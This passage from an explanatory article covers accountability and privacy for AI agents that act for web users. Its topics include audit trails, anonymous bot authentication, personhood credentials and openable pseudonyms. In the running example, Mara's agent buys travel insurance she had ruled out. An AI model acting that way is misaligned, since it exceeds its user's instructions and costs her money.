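| A delegated token | The airline's server had let this agent book for Mara's account | Whether she had ruled out extras, and whether someone copied the token |
| A mandate for the exact basket | Someone with the signing key approved €292, including the insurance | Whether Mara read the list, and what she had first asked for |
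| A mandate that allowed only a flight | The airline sold her something that the mandate didn't permit | Whether the airline can argue that the insurance was part of the fare |
| A full audit trail | She ruled out extras, and her agent ordered insurance anyway | Who has to pay, and whether each party recorded its part honestly |

The password is the only evidence here that any website can collect today without the operator's help. The airline would use it to argue that the purchase was Mara's.

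A signed request and a token are more useful together, because the signature links the order to the operator and the token links the agent to Mara's account. With both, she could give the operator evidence that its agent placed the order, but she would still need her own chat history to prove that the agent disobeyed her.

A full audit trail would weaken the operator's case, because its own record of Mara's request would contradict its agent's order. The operator might reply that the airline had ticked the box in advance. AUDIT's four types of record may not capture that, since an action record contains the order and not the page. The airline could save a copy of every page it shows, though it would gain little from keeping evidence against itself. Mara's best evidence of the ticked box may be a screenshot that her agent took before it pressed "Pay", if the operator kept it.

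## Can agents be held to account without identifying their users?

The records Mara could use to get her €12 back would also show where she shopped, what she asked for and how much she was willing to pay. Companies would have to collect such records for every purchase, because nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to complaints.

### What an agent's identity can reveal

Suppose an airline, a pharmacy and a job site all log the same identifier for Mara's agent. Each learns little from its own log, but a data broker that bought all three would learn that she is travelling, what medicine she takes and that she is looking for work. The broker could also link these facts to her name, because the airline has it from her ticket.

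Advertisers have linked people's visits in this way for years. Flanagan argued in December 2026 that agents could reveal much more, because a request to an agent contains the reasons for a visit. She imagines someone who needs a flight under a certain price that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A browsing history would show only that she looked at several airlines, but her instructions to an agent would reveal her purpose, budget and health, and which decisions she was willing to hand over.

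No company involved in the booking needs all of this. The airline might need to know about the medical condition, but not about the interview. Flanagan is mainly concerned that different services could link a person's activities through the information they exchange to establish trust in that person's agent. A site can identify the software without identifying its user, but a detailed mandate or audit trail might reveal who the user is.

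Web Bot Auth signatures avoid much of this problem if an operator uses the same key for many customers. Meunier and Major advise developers not to tie keys to individuals, to replace keys regularly, and to avoid signing information that could link a person's activity across contexts.

This advice doesn't help a student who runs an agent at home and publishes its key on her own domain. A site recognises the agent by the URL of its key directory, which stays the same when she changes the key. Every site the agent visits would see an address that belongs to one person. Meunier and Major accept this limit and say that anyone who doesn't want their agent to be identified should not use the protocol.

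A shared key protects Mara's privacy, but it leaves sites in the same position as Ezra's bank, which could only block all of her clients or none. A site needs a way to limit one user or bot without learning who it is.

### Proving something without showing it

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a site verify that a bot belongs to a vetted group without learning which member it is. They worry that sites that know bots' names will block bots that act in the public interest. A housing site could block a bot that looks for discrimination, and a government site could block one that tracks police activity. They warn that their draft, dated 19 July 2026, has not yet had significant security analysis.

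The system relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Mara has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Tom doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Mara tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Her correct answers convince Tom that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

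A computer can prove more complicated statements in a similar spirit, such as "I have a document signed by this organisation", without showing the document. For Mara's agent, the process would go like this:

1. The agent's operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots. It has to meet the anchor's policy, for instance by showing that it is a registered company or owns a domain.
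2. The anchor gives the operator an endorsement, which is a signed statement that the operator can use at many sites.
3. When the agent first visits the airline, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement from this anchor.
4. If the airline trusts the anchor, it issues a credential for its own site with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests a day.
5. The agent presents the credential with its later requests until it reaches the limit.

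The airline could ask for a full proof every time instead of using the credential, but general zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation and bandwidth.

An operator could try to get around the limit by using the same endorsement to collect a second credential. To prevent this, the proof includes a number called a nullifier, which might be calculated like this:

```
nullifier = hash(secret, "airline.example", "2026-12-01")
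```

The secret belongs to the endorsement and stays with the operator. If the agent uses the endorsement twice at this airline on the same day, the airline sees the same number twice and refuses the second attempt. At another airline the number is different, so the two airlines can't use it to match their records. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the protocol they build on doesn't seem to include the site's name when calculating the number yet. Without the name, an agent might be unable to use one endorsement at several sites.

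The underlying design comes from *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. The design hides each credential's state, such as the number of requests left, from the site. When the agent presents a credential, the airline can learn only whether at least one request remains. The airline then replaces the used credential with an updated one. Because each credential works only once and its replacement looks unrelated, the airline can't use the credentials to connect the agent's visits.

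### What a site gains and gives up

| What the airline may want to do | Can it do this with anonymous authentication? |
|---|---|
| Limit how many requests each bot makes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as belonging to a registered company or paying for access | Yes, if an anchor checks the condition |
| Show bots a different page from people | Yes, if the anchor endorses only bots |
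| Let a bot change its network address without losing access | Yes |
| Connect two visits by the same bot | No, which protects the bot's privacy |
| Put one particular bot on an allow list or a deny list | No |
| Audit what one bot has done | No |
| Check whether a bot obeys the rules for its name in robots.txt | No |

An airline could recover some control by trusting many small anchors, each with its own policy. But if an anchor has endorsed only three bots, the airline can nearly identify each one. Privacy depends on each anchor endorsing many bots, so that the airline learns less about any single visitor.

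The credential also can't hide what the airline learns in other ways, such as from Mara's cookie if her agent uses her logged-in session. Schlesinger and colleagues explain that timing can reveal something too, because a site may notice the delay while an agent obtains a new credential and connect the agent's next request to it.

The airline needs the passenger's name for the booking anyway. Anonymous authentication would be more useful for the searches beforehand, as long as Mara's agent made them without logging in and from an address that many users share.

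### Fifty registrations for fifty dollars

A usage limit works only if registrations are hard to get. Suppose the airline allows 1,000 requests a day per credential and an anchor charges $1 to register. Someone who wants to copy every fare on the site can register fifty times under different names. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate total access as X × E, where X is what one credential allows and E is the number of endorsements:

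1,000 × 50 = 50,000 requests a day, for $50

If a registration lasts a year, the $50 buys more than 18 million requests. The airline would see fifty well-behaved bots and could not tell from their credentials that one person controlled them all.

Rescorla and Barnes mention $100 as a possible fee. At that price the same access would cost $5,000, which might deter a small scraper but not a large company. Even the $100 for a single agent would deter a student. The airline could instead cut the limit to 100 requests a day, but it would have to do so for every bot this anchor endorses, because it can't tell the legitimate ones from the rest.

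Operators can also pool their allowances. If one visits only airline sites and another only hotel sites, each can use the other's spare allowance, and both double their access without registering again.

Some attacks need very few requests. A criminal may try one stolen password on each of 500 accounts and stay well within the limit. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that such patterns become harder to detect when the site can't link the requests to each other. The site can still use network addresses to look for them, as it does today.

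### Can a site penalise somebody it can't name?

Schlesinger and colleagues describe an arrangement in which Mara gets the endorsement instead of the operator, and her agent uses her credential. If the agent breaks the airline's rules, the airline can reduce the access stored in that credential. Mara then bears the consequences, although the airline never learns her name and can't connect the incident to her other visits.

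This works if the airline notices the problem while the agent is still there. If it discovers the problem a week later, it can't tell which credential to restrict, because the agent's later visits can't be distinguished from anyone else's. The airline could stop trusting the anchor that endorsed the agent, but the design by Schlesinger and colleagues also hides which of the airline's trusted anchors did so. They plan a way to measure how much abuse comes from each anchor's users, but that part of the draft is only a placeholder.

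Revoking an agent's access also doesn't compensate the victim. If an agent reserves forty seats and abandons them, the airline can turn it away next time, but can't recover the lost sales from an anonymous credential. Anonymous limits are a good way to control traffic, but they don't provide full accountability because nobody has to make up for the damage.

### One credential per person

Another way to stop somebody from registering fifty times is to give each person only one credential. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), when the main worry was fake accounts run by AI. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. The two basic requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that the person appears under a different pseudonym at each service, so that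 neither the services nor the issuer can connect her activities.

Adler and colleagues suggested that people could use such credentials to vouch for AI agents acting for them. If the airline accepted only these credentials, the scraper with fifty registrations would need credentials from fifty people. But he might be able to get them, since some people would rent theirs out for a few dollars. If the airline trusted several issuers, he could also get a credential of his own from each. With three issuers, one person could make 3,000 requests a day instead of 1,000.

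The issuer has to recognise people who have already registered, which usually requires a government document or a biometric check. People without documents could lose access to services that demand a credential. World ID, which Tools for Humanity helped develop, uses iris scans for its strongest check, and these have led to conflicts with authorities in several countries. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data the project had collected there.

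By late 2026, interest had moved from fake accounts to agents with many users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) addresses these agents in its Trusted Agent Delegation framework. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent, which would solve the problem of Ezra's bank.

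How well such an ID protects people depends on how the operator calculates it. If it is simply a hash of Mara's email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. If it is the same at every site, data brokers can use it as they would her name. To avoid both problems, the operator would have to include a secret key and the name of the site in the calculation. The bank could then recognise a returning user, but couldn't match her to a customer elsewhere.

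### Pseudonyms that somebody can open

*Personhood Credentials* doesn't help a shop that needs compensation from a particular customer. In *AI agents need collars, not passports*, Mõtsküla criticises Estonia's plan to give AI agents their own identity codes. He thinks a code wouldn't establish what matters, which is what the agent may do and who answers for it, so the agent's permission should point to a responsible person or company, like the owner's tag on a collar.

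Anyone who meets a dog can read its collar. An agent's tag could instead be sealed, so that a site could keep it but not read it. Cryptographers have worked on this idea since David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. In a group signature, any member can sign for the group anonymously, but a designated party can find out who signed. For Mara, a similar system might work like this:

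1. An identity provider checks who she is and gives her a credential.
2. When her agent visits a shop, it uses a pseudonym made for that shop. It also sends her identity, encrypted so that only a party called the opener can read it.
3. A zero-knowledge proof shows the shop that the encrypted identity is the one on her credential. Without the proof, her agent could send a false name or random characters.
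4. The shop stores the encrypted identity with the order.
5. If a serious dispute arises, the shop sends the encrypted identity and its evidence to the opener, which decides whether the conditions for opening it have been met.

The conditions for revealing an identity might be a court order or proof that a payment was fraudulent. Encryption can't enforce these conditions, because someone has to judge the evidence. The opener can read the identity at any time, and only rules and supervision stop it from doing so without good reason. The choice of opener is therefore the most important decision in the design.

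| Who can open the pseudonym | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | It usually knows its customers already, so no new company has to learn who they are | It may refuse if the records would show its own mistake |
| The identity provider | It has already checked the user's identity | It could expose people at every site that accepts its credentials |
| A court | A judge can weigh the evidence and hear both sides | It is too slow and expensive for €12, and the shop may be in another country |
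| Any two of three independent bodies | One dishonest or hacked body can't open anything alone | A government may be able to force two of them to cooperate |

The last option is the safest for serious cases, especially if the three bodies are in different countries. Each would hold a share of the decryption key, and two shares would be enough to read the identity. The bodies could also publish how many pseudonyms they open and tell the people affected, with a delay if a warning would ruin an investigation. But somebody would have to pay for this, and the first shops to use it would probably find it too cumbersome.

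Most disputes are too small to justify revealing the user's identity. A shop could send its complaint and the user's pseudonym to the agent's operator, which could pay the shop without naming the user and then settle the matter with her. Mõtsküla describes a similar rule in Roman law, under which an owner who appointed a slave to run a business or a ship had unlimited liability for the resulting debts. An operator would probably not accept unlimited liability for every user, but it could guarantee purchases up to, say, €500 and require identification for larger ones.

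Mara is the one complaining in her own dispute, so nobody would need to reveal the identity behind her pseudonym against her will. She could prove that the pseudonym was hers and give the airline her name.

### Would vetting bodies become gatekeepers?

Anonymous authentication and identity checks both need somebody to decide who qualifies. Ordinary signatures don't, but sites may still come to rely on a few companies to tell them which signers to trust. Nottingham describes the fear that a standard for authenticating bots could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate. That would make it harder for new bots to get started and could make some markets more centralised.

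Some people also value bots as a check on powerful sites, such as when bots compare prices. Nottingham points out that some bots are run by very powerful companies. A local newspaper that blocks a trillion-dollar company's crawler, for example, is not abusing its power.

Cloudflare shows how a network company can acquire this kind of influence. Its directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, Biometric Update reports. In 2026, Cloudflare also introduced an "Accountable" label for companies that run crawlers. To get it, they have to meet these conditions or commit to a date for meeting them:

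- Site owners can opt out of AI training.
- Site owners can opt out of AI-generated search summaries.
- Site owners can see how the company uses each of their pages.
- The company publicly confirms that opting out of training won't affect a site's search ranking.

Apple, Google and Microsoft have the label. If a site's owner blocks AI training, Cloudflare also blocks crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, unless they have the label.

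These are reasonable things for a publisher to ask for, and site owners had little bargaining power before. But one company, Cloudflare, wrote the conditions and decides who meets them. It recommends that new sites with advertising block AI agents on pages that show adverts, and that other sites let them in. Owners can change this setting at any time, but many will probably accept the recommendation. Mara's agent could then be unable to read a travel site's fares because of a setting the owner barely looked at.

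The large companies also write many of the proposals. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft on agent cards by Guerreiro and colleagues comes from Cloudflare and Amazon. This is unsurprising, since people at these companies understand the traffic better than almost anyone, but the companies also stand to gain if sites need help deciding which agents to admit.

Proponents of signing reply that a new operator can publish a key without asking anyone's permission, and that a site that gets its list of bots from a registry can still download the keys directly from the operators. They add that signing lets small operators that rent their network addresses keep their reputation with sites when those addresses change.

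These replies are convincing about the protocol itself, but the objection is mainly about how companies will use the protocol. If a network company's default setting determines which agents millions of sites admit, a small operator gains little from being allowed to publish a key.

Anonymous authentication would reduce one form of this power, because a site or network company could no longer single out a bot it disliked. But an anchor would first have to endorse the bot. Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. They also suggest that a large network company could run its own anchor. That company could then refuse to endorse a bot, which would keep it off every site that accepted only that anchor.

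Schlesinger and colleagues try to limit this by letting many kinds of organisation act as anchors and letting each site choose its own. A bank, a newspaper or a forum could endorse people who already have an account there. They admit that larger companies that control access still have an advantage, since they see more behaviour and can apply one limit across more sites.

Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' encryption keys. The non-profit Let's Encrypt made certificates easier to get by giving them away, and any site can have as many as it reasonably needs. An anchor can't do the same as easily, because endorsements don't limit anything if anyone can get an unlimited number. It has to ration them by requiring payment, documents or an existing account, and each of these requirements will exclude some honest people.
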